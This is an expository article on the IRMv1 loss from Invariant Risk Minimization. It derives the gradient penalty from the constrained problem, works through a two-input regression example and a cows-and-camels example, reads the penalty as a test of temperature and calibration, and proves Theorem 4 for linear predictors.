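# The IRMv1 gradient penalty: replacing a trained classifier with the constant 1

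## Environments, invariant predictors and the problem IRMv1 simplifies

IRMv1 is a loss function for training a predictor on data from several sources, in the hope that it will also work on data from unseen sources. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (July 2019) as a practical substitute for a more demanding problem, invariant risk minimization (IRM), which the paper states exactly but does not try to solve directly. The value of IRMv1 is still in dispute. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report good results with it on text classification but describe its usefulness for language tasks as debated. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited.

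### Environments and risk

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training examples and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss, where the loss scores one prediction against the true label. ERM works well when future data resemble the training data, but it can fail badly when they don't. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying by background colour, and then mislabel a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other, the difference is a clue that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

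Pooling throws that clue away. IRM therefore keeps the sources apart and calls each one an environment: a source of data for the same prediction task, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. An environment might be a country, a hospital, a year or a measuring instrument. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

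and ERM minimizes the sum of $R^e(f)$ over the set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$. (Summing risks and pooling examples amount to the same thing when the environments are equally large.)

Arjovsky and colleagues set IRM the harder goal of keeping the worst risk low over a much larger set of environments, $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, most of which supply no training data. As Arjovsky (2019) stresses at the start of his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, no method can reach that goal without some assumption that links the training environments to $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. IRM assumes that some part of the relation between input and label holds in every environment, and that comparing a few environments is enough to find it.

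### Invariant predictors

To make this precise, split the predictor into two steps. A representation $\Phi$ maps the input to features, and a classifier $w$ maps the features to a prediction, so that $f = w \circ \Phi$. (The IRM papers say "classifier" even when the task is regression.) The representation gives an invariant predictor if a single classifier $w$ is optimal on top of it in every environment at once:

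$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the features. One classifier can therefore be best in every environment if and only if, for every feature value $h$, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ is the same in all environments where $h$ occurs. How often each feature value occurs can still vary between environments. A feature whose relation to the label changes between environments is called a spurious feature.

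Before IRM, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed another way to look for stable relations, called invariant causal prediction. It tests subsets of the input variables and keeps those whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky lists three drawbacks of this method. First, $d$ input variables have $2^d$ subsets to test, which is about a billion for 30 variables. Second, if the assumed model is even mildly wrong, the tests on regression errors leave no useful predictor. Third, searching through subsets of pixels makes little sense for images, the case that matters most to him, because the cow is not always in the same pixels. IRM learns $\Phi$ instead of searching through subsets, so the stable quantity can be any function of the input.

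### The IRM problem

Many representations may pass the invariance test, including useless ones, so IRM also asks for accuracy. In symbols:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

IRM chooses the representation and classifier with the lowest total risk among all pairs in which the classifier is optimal in each training environment taken separately. ERM minimizes the same objective without this constraint.

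The constraint also makes the problem hard, because each of its conditions is itself a minimization. Suppose $\Phi$ is a neural network. To check one setting of its weights, one has to find the best classifier on its features in each of two environments and see whether one choice of $w$ serves for both. Each gradient step changes $\Phi$ and therefore the features, so both minimizations must be repeated. Over 10,000 training steps, that makes 20,000 inner minimizations. Choosing a sensible step for $\Phi$ also requires knowing how the inner solutions would shift in response to it. Optimization researchers call such a problem bi-level. Lopez-Paz adds that this one is non-convex, so a descent method may settle on a poor solution.

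Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give a reason to think that better programming would not remove the difficulty. They study linear regression in two environments whose covariances are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty subset of the variables has the same, non-zero least-squares coefficients in both environments. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide this for every input in time polynomial in the number of variables. The problem stays hard even when the data are rich enough to determine the right answer. The theorem does not carry over directly to IRM, because it concerns choosing among given variables, whereas IRM allows any function $\Phi$. Still, it makes a fast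 and exact general method for finding invariances look unlikely, and so makes an approximation such as IRMv1 more attractive.

### A worked example with two inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate all this with a small regression problem, and it is simple enough to solve by hand. Three equations generate the data, in this order:

$$X_1 = \text{Gaussian noise of variance } s, \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } s, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } 1.$$

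The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, which is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$, which is an effect of $Y$. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$.

Consider the three possible least-squares regressions. On $X_1$ alone, the coefficient is 1, because $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise that is independent of it. On $X_2$ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$, which is $2s/(2s+1)$. For the regression on both, note that $X_2 - X_1$ is the noise in $Y$ plus the noise in $X_2$, and that the first accounts for a share $s/(s+1)$ of the variance of that sum. The best prediction is therefore

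$$\hat Y = X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1}(X_2 - X_1) = \frac{1}{s+1}X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1}X_2.$$

Putting in the two values of $s$ gives the following coefficients, with the mean squared error of each regression in its own environment.

| Inputs used | Coefficients, $s=10$ | Coefficients, $s=20$ | Squared error, $s=10$ | Squared error, $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
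| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficients in both environments. It is also by far the least accurate of the three on the training data.

ERM minimizes the summed risk of the two environments, which gives $\hat Y = 0.0625\,X_1 + 0.9375\,X_2$. Its squared error is about 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, against 10 and 20 for the rule $\hat Y = X_1$. The pooled training data give no reason to reject the ERM predictor. If $s$ falls to 0.1 in a new environment, however, its error is still about 0.88, nearly all of it from the noise in $X_2$, while the error of $\hat Y = X_1$ drops to 0.1. The gap is much larger if something breaks the link between $Y$ and $X_2$ and holds $X_2$ at one million. The ERM predictions are then off by more than 900,000, and the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ is unaffected. Arjovsky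 and colleagues include changes of this kind in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, which allows any change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and any noise variance in $Y$ up to a fixed limit. Over that set, $\hat Y = X_1$ is the only predictor whose worst-case risk is finite.

How much this favours invariance depends on which environments one expects to meet. If the equation for $X_2$ never changes and $s$ stays above roughly 0.88, the ERM predictor is better than the invariant one in every environment. Gu and colleagues also criticise invariant predictors in general for losing accuracy wherever the unstable feature is still informative.

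IRM, for its part, selects $X_1$. Take four candidate representations:

- $\Phi(x) = x_1$ satisfies the constraint, because the classifier that returns its input unchanged is optimal in both environments. The total risk is $10 + 20 = 30$.
- $\Phi(x) = x_2$ fails, because the optimal coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other.
- $\Phi(x) = (x_1, x_2)$ fails for the same reason.
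- $\Phi(x) = 0$ satisfies the constraint, since a prediction of zero is then the best available in both environments. Its total risk is $20 + 40 = 60$, the summed variance of $Y$.

Of the two invariant representations, $x_1$ and zero, $x_1$ has the lower total risk. The zero representation shows that invariance alone does not guarantee a useful predictor.

In this example, IRM relies on the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$ being the same in both environments. Under squared error, the optimal classifier depends only on this expected value. The variance of $X_1$ doubles from the first environment to the second, so a method that looks for features with the same distribution everywhere, as many domain-adaptation methods do, would reject the only feature worth keeping. The variance of the regression error also doubles, which rules out invariant causal prediction because it requires the error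 distribution to be the same in every environment.

### The IRMv1 objective

IRMv1 replaces the constrained problem with one loss and no inner minimization:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

In the IRM problem, $\Phi$ produced features for a classifier to use, but in IRMv1 it is the whole predictor. Its output is the prediction itself or, in classification, the logits (the raw scores that another function turns into probabilities). The first term, summed over environments, is the total risk, as in ERM.

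The classifier is reduced to a single number, $w$, that multiplies the output of $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues call it a "dummy" classifier. Its value stays at 1.0 throughout training, so it never changes a prediction. It appears in the formula only so that one can differentiate with respect to it. If $\Phi$ has several outputs, as in a ten-class problem, the same number multiplies all of them. Fixing $w$ loses less generality than one might expect, because $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling of $w$, and for linear predictors a theorem in the 2019 paper shows that a single number is enough.

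The derivative in the second term is the rate at which the risk in environment $e$ would change if we scaled up all the model's outputs slightly. The IRMv1 penalty is the sum of the squares of these derivatives over environments. The user sets the penalty weight $\lambda \geq 0$. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is plain ERM, and larger values trade accuracy on the training environments for a smaller penalty.

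Grunenwald and colleagues state that $w$ is not a trainable part of the model and that the gradient of the penalty passes through to the parameters of $\Phi$, so the formula does not train two components against each other. In their experiments, they train one linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT encoder (a small pretrained language model). Most practitioners would call that layer the classifier, but in IRMv1 it belongs to $\Phi$, and the dummy $w$ multiplies its output. ERM and IRMv1 therefore train the same weights in these experiments, and only the loss differs.

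Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that earlier work often uses the name IRM for both the exact problem and IRMv1, although the two can lead to very different predictors even in simple cases. The 2019 paper itself uses the IRMv1 loss for training in its experiments but lists the method as IRM in its table of results on coloured digits.

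## How the constraint becomes a squared derivative

The 2019 derivation goes from the IRM problem to the IRMv1 loss in seven steps, most of which fix a defect that the previous step introduced. The first step applies to any loss and any classifier. The second narrows the problem to squared error and a linear classifier, and the last extends the result to other losses.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

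Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes a little when the model changes a little. The IRM constraint is not of that kind, because a classifier either is optimal in an environment or is not. Finite data make this worse: even on a truly invariant representation, sampling noise gives two environments slightly different optimal classifiers, so hardly anything useful satisfies the constraint exactly. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore begin by turning the constraint into a penalty:

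$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e) \big].$$

The function $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$, applied on top of $\Phi$, is from optimal in environment $e$. It should be differentiable in both $\Phi$ and $w$, and should be zero only when $w$ is optimal.

A natural candidate for the penalty is the excess risk, the risk of $w$ minus the lowest risk any classifier could reach on the same features. But finding that lowest risk requires the inner minimization that made IRM computationally demanding. The second step avoids this minimization by moving to linear least squares, where the best classifier has a formula.

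### Measuring the violation under squared error

Let $\Phi(x)$ be a vector of features and $w$ a vector of coefficients, so that the prediction is $w^\top \Phi(x)$. If the matrix below is invertible, the best coefficients in environment $e$ are

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big],$$

and the third step tries the obvious penalty, the squared distance from $w$ to them, $\mathbb{D}_{dist} = \|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$.

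The problem appears in the two-input example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $s$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the number $c$ sets how much of $X_2$ enters the representation. Since $w$ gives the second feature zero weight, the prediction is $x_1$ for every $c$, but $w$ is optimal in both environments only at $c = 0$.

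For $c \neq 0$, least squares would like to use $X_2$. Its coefficients on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(s+1)$, as computed earlier, so its coefficients on the two features are $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(c(s+1))$. The penalty is then

$$\mathbb{D}_{dist} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{s+1}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{s}{c(s+1)}\Big)^2 = \Big(\frac{s}{s+1}\Big)^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\Big).$$

At $c = 0$ the second feature is always zero, so its coefficient makes no difference. The classifier $w = (1, 0)$ is then optimal, and the distance to the nearest optimal classifier is zero. But the penalty is very large when $c$ is close to zero. With $s = 10$, it is 83 at $c = 0.1$ and over 8,000 at $c = 0.01$, because a smaller feature needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect.

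Arjovsky and colleagues give as a second fault that the penalty approaches zero as $c$ grows, and Arjovsky repeats this in his thesis. This is wrong for the coefficients in their own example. For large $c$ the term $1/c^2$ vanishes, but the factor in front of it stays, so the limit is $(s/(s+1))^2$, which is about 0.83 at $s = 10$ and 0.91 at $s = 20$. Correcting this error does little to improve the case for the penalty, because $\mathbb{D}_{dist}$ still falls steadily as $c$ moves away from zero on either side, so gradient descent on it leads away from the invariant representation.

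*Invariant Risk Minimization* also reports that heavy regularization of the least-squares step does not help. A ridge term, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it, removes the jump. But with a constant of 1 and $s = 10$, the penalty rises from 0.008 at $c = 0$ to about 2.8 near $c = 0.32$, then falls towards 0.85 as $c$ grows. Gradient descent on the penalty from $c = 1$ therefore increases $c$, moving it away from the minimum near 0.

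The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, and the fourth step undoes it. Multiplying $w - w^e_\Phi$ by the matrix gives

$$\mathbb{D}_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big] w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e) Y^e\big] \Big\|^2 .$$

The expression inside the norm is zero exactly when $w$ satisfies the normal equations, the conditions that characterize a least-squares solution. They require the average product of each feature and the prediction error to be zero. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which uses IRMv1 as a baseline for image classifiers, still describes the penalty as the squared norm of the normal-equations residual.

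In the example, the prediction error is $X_1 - Y$, which is the negative of the noise in $Y$. That noise is independent of $X_1$, so the first condition holds. The noise is also part of $X_2$, so the second average is $-cs$. So $\mathbb{D}_{lin} = c^2 s^2$, which is a parabola in $c$ with its minimum at $c = 0$. The two penalties compare as follows in the environment with $s = 10$.

| $c$ | $\mathbb{D}_{dist}$ | $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ |
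|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

$\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ is a polynomial in $w$ and in the outputs of $\Phi$, so it is continuous, and computing it requires no matrix inverse. It is still not convex in general, as Arjovsky and colleagues warn.

### Why the classifier has to be fixed

Training $\Phi$ and $w$ together on this penalty runs into a loophole. Multiply every feature by a number $g$ and divide every coefficient by $g$. The predictions stay exactly the same, and so does the risk. The residual of the normal equations becomes

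$$\mathbb{E}\big[g\Phi\, g\Phi^\top\big]\frac{w}{g} - \mathbb{E}\big[g\Phi\, Y\big] = g\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi\Phi^\top\big] w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi Y\big]\Big),$$

so the penalty is multiplied by $g^2$. Letting $g$ go to zero makes the penalty as small as one likes without changing the predictor at all.

The ERM solution of the running example, $0.0625\,x_1 + 0.9375\,x_2$, shows how cheap this is. With the raw inputs as features, $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ comes to about 0.098 in each environment. With features a hundred times smaller and coefficients of 6.25 and 93.75, it is about 0.00001. The predictor still leans on $X_2$ as heavily as before. ($\mathbb{D}_{dist}$ has the same loophole in the other direction, since it is divided by $g^2$.)

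The fifth step closes the loophole by choosing a non-zero vector $\tilde w$ in advance and never training it. If $\Phi$ shrinks, the predictions shrink too, and the risk term penalizes the change.

Fixing $w$ sounds like a severe restriction, but it excludes no predictor. For any invertible map $\Psi$ from features to features,

$$w \circ \Phi = (w \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ \Phi).$$

The right-hand side is the same predictor, split differently between the classifier and the representation. An invertible linear map can turn any non-zero vector into any other, so one can always choose $\Psi$ to make the classifier $\tilde w$ and include $\Psi$ in the representation. The classifier remains optimal because classifiers on $\Psi \circ \Phi$ can express exactly the same predictions as those on $\Phi$. The argument requires a trainable representation that can absorb a linear map, such as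 a network whose last layer before $\tilde w$ is linear. It doesn't apply to a frozen encoder with nothing trainable on top.

The vector $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$ is as good a choice of $\tilde w$ as any other, and it makes the prediction equal to the first feature. The remaining features then affect only the penalty, where each adds one more condition. Training can satisfy these conditions without changing the risk by setting those features to zero. This happened with $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, where the prediction was always $x_1$ and minimizing the penalty drove $c$ to zero.

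The sixth step therefore drops the unused features. $\Phi$ now outputs a single number, written $f(x)$ from here on, and the classifier is the scalar 1.0. By the theorem mentioned earlier, this is enough for linear predictors.

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, give a different explanation of why the classifier can be a constant. Total variation measures how much a function changes over its domain. They let $w$ depend on the environment and take the expectation over $w$ of the risk plus its squared gradient, which leaves only $\Phi$ to optimize. Unlike the argument from invertible maps, theirs assumes that the environment affects the risk through $w$ and not through $\Phi$. This is a strong assumption during training, because $\Phi$ is free of environmental effects only if the method has already succeeded.

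### From the residual to a derivative

With one output and $w = 1$, the normal equations shrink to the single condition $\mathbb{E}[f(X^e)(f(X^e) - Y^e)] = 0$. The seventh step recognizes this expression as a derivative. Multiply the output by $w$, write down the squared error, and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(w f - Y)^2\big]\Big|_{w=1} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(f - Y)\big].$$

The square of this derivative is four times $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ can absorb the factor of 4. The derivative with respect to $w$ on the left-hand side exists for any differentiable loss, not just squared error, and automatic differentiation computes it without a formula. Its square is the IRMv1 penalty.

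The derivative is positive if scaling all the predictions down slightly would lower the risk in that environment, and negative if scaling them up slightly would. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) describes the penalty as capturing how much locally scaling the representation can improve it.

For the ERM predictor of the running example, the derivative is $+0.59$ at $s = 10$ and $-0.59$ at $s = 20$. Under squared error the best multiplier is $\mathbb{E}[fY]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, which is 0.985 in the first environment and 1.008 in the second, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first and slightly too small in the second. The derivatives sum to zero because ERM minimizes the total risk, so rescaling its output cannot lower that risk. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding, which prevents cancellation between environments. For the invariant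 predictor $x_1$, both derivatives are zero.

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) studies a small two-layer model with a single input, in which the two weights multiply to one effective coefficient $\beta$. The derivative of a quadratic risk with respect to the scaling is $-a_e\beta + q_e\beta^2$, where $a_e$ and $q_e$ are constants of the environment. It is zero at $\beta = a_e/q_e$, the best coefficient in that environment, and at $\beta = 0$. For $X_2$ alone, the best coefficients in the two environments are 0.952 and 0.976, so no non-zero $\beta$ gives a zero penalty in both. The penalty is always zero at $\beta = 0$, and training can get stuck there, with the model outputting zero.

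For IRMv1 with squared error or cross-entropy, a zero derivative at $w = 1$ means that no other multiplier gives a lower risk. These losses are convex in the model's output, and the output $w f(x)$ is linear in $w$, so the risk is convex in $w$ however complicated the network inside $f$ is. Lai and Wang object that in deep learning the risk is usually not convex in $w$, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient and may even pick out a maximum. Arjovsky raises the same problem in his thesis for nonlinear classifiers, where the gradient can vanish at meaningless saddle points. This objection applies to attempts to extend the penalty to a multi-layer $w$, but not to IRMv1 with these two losses. Separately, the loss is still non-convex in the parameters of $\Phi$.

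### In classification, a test of temperature

For two classes, let $Y$ be 0 or 1, let $f$ be the logit, and let $p = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$ be the predicted probability that $Y = 1$. With the scaling included, the logistic loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{wf}) - wfY$. Its derivative at $w = 1$ is $f(p - Y)$, so the penalty in each environment is the square of

$$\frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(p - Y)\big].$$

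Multiplying all logits by a common factor is known as temperature scaling when it is used to calibrate a trained network. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the probabilities of modern networks tend to be overconfident and that this one-parameter correction works surprisingly well. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out data. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the predicted class never changes.

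The dummy classifier $w$ is the inverse temperature, $1/T$. Guo and colleagues implement temperature scaling by inserting a constant multiplier between the logits and the softmax, which they keep at 1 during training and fit afterwards. IRMv1 never fits the multiplier. Instead, it penalizes the network during training according to how steeply the loss in each environment changes as the multiplier moves away from 1. Because fitting the multiplier is a one-dimensional convex problem, the penalty is zero exactly when $T = 1$ is the best temperature in every training environment separately. A positive derivative means the model is overconfident in that environment, and a negative one means it is underconfident.

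The cows and camels example shows how this exposes a spurious feature. Suppose that both countries have equally many of each animal, and that the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 80% of photographs in the first country and 90% in the second. A classifier that uses only the background, trained on both countries together, will assign a probability of 85% to the matching animal, so its logits are $\pm 1.73$. Its derivative is $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.80) = +0.087$ in the first country and $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.90) = -0.087$ in the second. The best temperatures are 1.25 and 0.79, and no single network output can make both temperatures equal to 1 while relying on the background alone. If a classifier instead uses the animal's shape, is right 75% of the time in both countries, and assigns a probability of 75% to its answer, its derivative is zero in both.

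The background classifier has the lower cross-entropy, 0.85 against 1.12 when summed over the two countries, and its penalty is only 0.015. The weight $\lambda$ must therefore exceed about 19 before the shape classifier has the lower IRMv1 loss. If the background matched the animal in 85% of photographs in both countries, the background classifier's penalty would be zero and no $\lambda$ would help. This is why Grunenwald and colleagues stress that spurious correlations must vary across the training environments.

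The temperature interpretation suggests that the penalty should improve calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports that raising $\lambda$ improved calibration in the test environment on coloured digits. The formula does not guarantee this improvement, since the penalty uses only the training environments.

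Having the optimal temperature is a much weaker condition than being calibrated. A model is calibrated in an environment if, among all inputs that receive a probability of 70%, the label is 1 in 70% of cases, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration makes $\mathbb{E}[f(p - Y)]$ zero, because $p$ then equals the average label at each value of $f$. But this expectation can also be zero for an uncalibrated model, because errors at different logits can cancel. Suppose that half the inputs in an environment get a logit of 1 (a probability of 73%) and half get a logit of 2 (88%), while the true frequency is 83.1% in both groups. The groups should therefore get the same probability, but the penalty is still zero because the two errors, weighted by their logits, cancel.

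Arjovsky and colleagues recognized that testing only linear classifiers could give non-invariant predictors a zero penalty, but left open whether the risk term would always discard them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues proved in 2021 that it does not, using a problem with just two binary features, one of them spurious. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) use the same problem to compare the IRMv1 penalty with a test of calibration. They plot classifiers as points in a plane. In each environment, the classifiers with a zero IRMv1 penalty form lines, while the calibrated ones are isolated points. Some lines from the two environments cross, and the crossing with the lowest training loss is a classifier that uses the spurious feature. Penalizing calibration error in each environment leaves only the correct invariant classifier and a trivial constant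 one.

Wald and colleagues also trained 300 models on coloured digits, 100 each with ERM, IRM and their own method, and measured average calibration error and the IRMv1 penalty on held-out data from the training environments. Both were negatively correlated with accuracy in the test environment, but the correlation was stronger for calibration error ($-0.92$), which measures the stricter condition, than for the penalty ($-0.59$).

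### What the penalty does to individual examples

The closed form also shows how the penalty alters training. Code the label as $y = \pm 1$, so that the margin $m = yf$ is positive when the model classifies an example correctly. With $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, the derivative in environment $e$ becomes $C^e = \mathbb{E}[\ell'(m)\,m]$, the same quantity as before in different notation. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) tracks $C^e$ during simulated training and interprets its effect as a dynamic reweighting of the ERM gradient. Differentiating the loss $R^e + \lambda (C^e)^2$ gives the weights. Relative to ERM, the gradient from an example with margin $m$ is multiplied by

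$$1 + 2\lambda C^e\big(1 - m\,\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The last bracket is positive for margins below about 1.28 and negative for margins above that. In an environment where the model is overconfident, $C^e$ is positive, so misclassified examples count for more and examples with large margins count for less. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the factor for large margins turns negative, and training lowers the confidence of correct predictions. Where the model is underconfident, the effect is the opposite, and a strong penalty can push misclassified examples further in the wrong direction.

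*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that in the extreme case of an environment with a single example, training may alternate between gradient descent and gradient ascent on that example. At a margin of 0.5, for instance, the factor is $1 - 0.26\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 3.9, the factor is negative and a gradient step makes a correct prediction less certain. With thousands of examples, $C^e$ is an average and no single point determines its sign, but the sign of the factor can still differ between examples.

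### Several outputs

With $K$ classes the network outputs $K$ logits $f_1, \ldots, f_K$, and the derivation does not settle what $w$ should be. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all the logits by the same scalar. Let $p_k$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, and let $Y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy then has the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[f_k(p_k - Y_k)\big].$$

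This is still one condition per environment. The average logit of the true class must equal the average of the logits weighted by their predicted probabilities. Guo and colleagues arrive at the same equality when they show that temperature scaling is equivalent to maximizing the entropy of the predictions subject to a constraint on the logits.

Choe and colleagues observe that the 2019 derivation concentrated on a single output. For $K$ classes they make $w$ a vector of $K$ ones, each multiplying its own logit. The gradient then has $K$ components, and the penalty is the sum of their squares:

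$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f_k(p_k - Y_k)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The vector version requires each component to be zero. If the component for cows is $+0.2$, the one for camels is $-0.2$ and all others are zero, the scalar version gives a penalty of 0 and the vector version gives 0.08. Any model that has zero penalty under the vector version also has zero penalty under the scalar version.

In the stricter, vector version, two networks with identical predictions can have different penalties. Adding the same constant $a$ to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. It also leaves the scalar penalty unchanged, because the differences $p_k - Y_k$ sum to zero on each example. But in the vector version it shifts component $k$ by $a$ times the gap between the average predicted probability of class $k$ and its actual frequency. If that gap is 0.02, adding 10 to every logit shifts the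 component by 0.2.

We can't easily tell from first principles how much the extra conditions matter in practice. Guo and colleagues compared the corresponding corrections, a single temperature for all logits and a separate multiplier and offset for each logit, and found that the learned multipliers were nearly equal. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, either correction reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. But their data came from a single distribution. If a spurious feature affects only a few classes, the errors of those classes may well differ between environments in ways that a single temperature averages out.

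A third version, in *Moment Alignment* (2025), writes the IRMv1 penalty as the squared norm of the gradient with respect to all the parameters $\theta$ of the classifier head. For a linear head without offsets, the scalar derivative is the inner product of $\theta$ with this gradient, so the scalar version tests only one direction. Requiring the full gradient to vanish in every environment is closer to the original IRM constraint, since it makes the whole head optimal on the given features. But the head is now trainable, which brings back the loophole that fixing $w$ had closed. Dividing the features by 100 and multiplying the head by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the penalty by a factor of 10,000.

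## What the penalty guarantees for linear predictors

The derivation relied on Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper to reduce the classifier to a single number. That theorem gives the exact conditions under which a linear predictor has zero IRMv1 penalty, but it covers only the training environments. Whether such a predictor also works in new environments depends on how many training environments there are and how they differ.

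### Theorem 4 and its proof

A linear predictor is a vector $v$ of $d$ weights, one per input, and its prediction is $v^\top x$. We can split it into two linear steps. A matrix $\Phi$ first computes $p$ features, one per row, and a vector $w$ of $p$ coefficients then combines them. The prediction is then $w^\top \Phi x$, so $v = \Phi^\top w$. Let $R^e(v)$ be the risk of $v$ in environment $e$, and $\nabla R^e(v)$ its gradient with respect to the $d$ weights.

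Arjovsky and colleagues assume that every $R^e$ is convex and differentiable. They then prove that the following two statements are equivalent:

- There are $\Phi$ and $w$ with $v = \Phi^\top w$ such that $w$ minimizes $R^e(\Phi^\top \bar w)$ over all $\bar w$, in every environment at once.
- $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment.

Suppose that such a $\Phi$ and $w$ exist. A differentiable function has a zero gradient at its minimum, and by the chain rule the gradient of $R^e(\Phi^\top \bar w)$ with respect to $\bar w$, taken at $w$, is $\Phi \nabla R^e(v)$. So $\Phi \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. Multiplying on the left by $w^\top$ gives

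$$w^\top \Phi \nabla R^e(v) = v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0.$$

This half of the proof doesn't need convexity.

For the converse, suppose that $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. Take the simplest possible split: $\Phi$ has the single row $v^\top$, and the classifier is the number 1. The competing classifiers are the other numbers $\bar w$, and each of them gives the predictor $\bar w v$. The chain rule now gives

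$$\frac{d}{d\bar w} R^e(\bar w v)\Big|_{\bar w = 1} = v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0.$$

Because the risk is convex in $\bar w$, it has its minimum wherever its derivative is zero. So 1 is the best classifier in every environment.

IRMv1 squares the derivative on the left-hand side of the last formula. For linear predictors with a convex loss, the IRMv1 penalty is therefore zero exactly when $v$ is a linear invariant predictor, meaning that some linear representation makes the same linear classifier optimal in all the training environments. Fixing the classifier to the number 1 thus allows the same set of predictors as using a vector-valued classifier.

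*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, by Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, restates the theorem for all differentiable losses without requiring convexity, which makes the claim too strong. For instance, if the loss is the squared difference between the label and a sigmoid output, the risk need not be convex in $\bar w$, so a zero derivative no longer guarantees a minimum.

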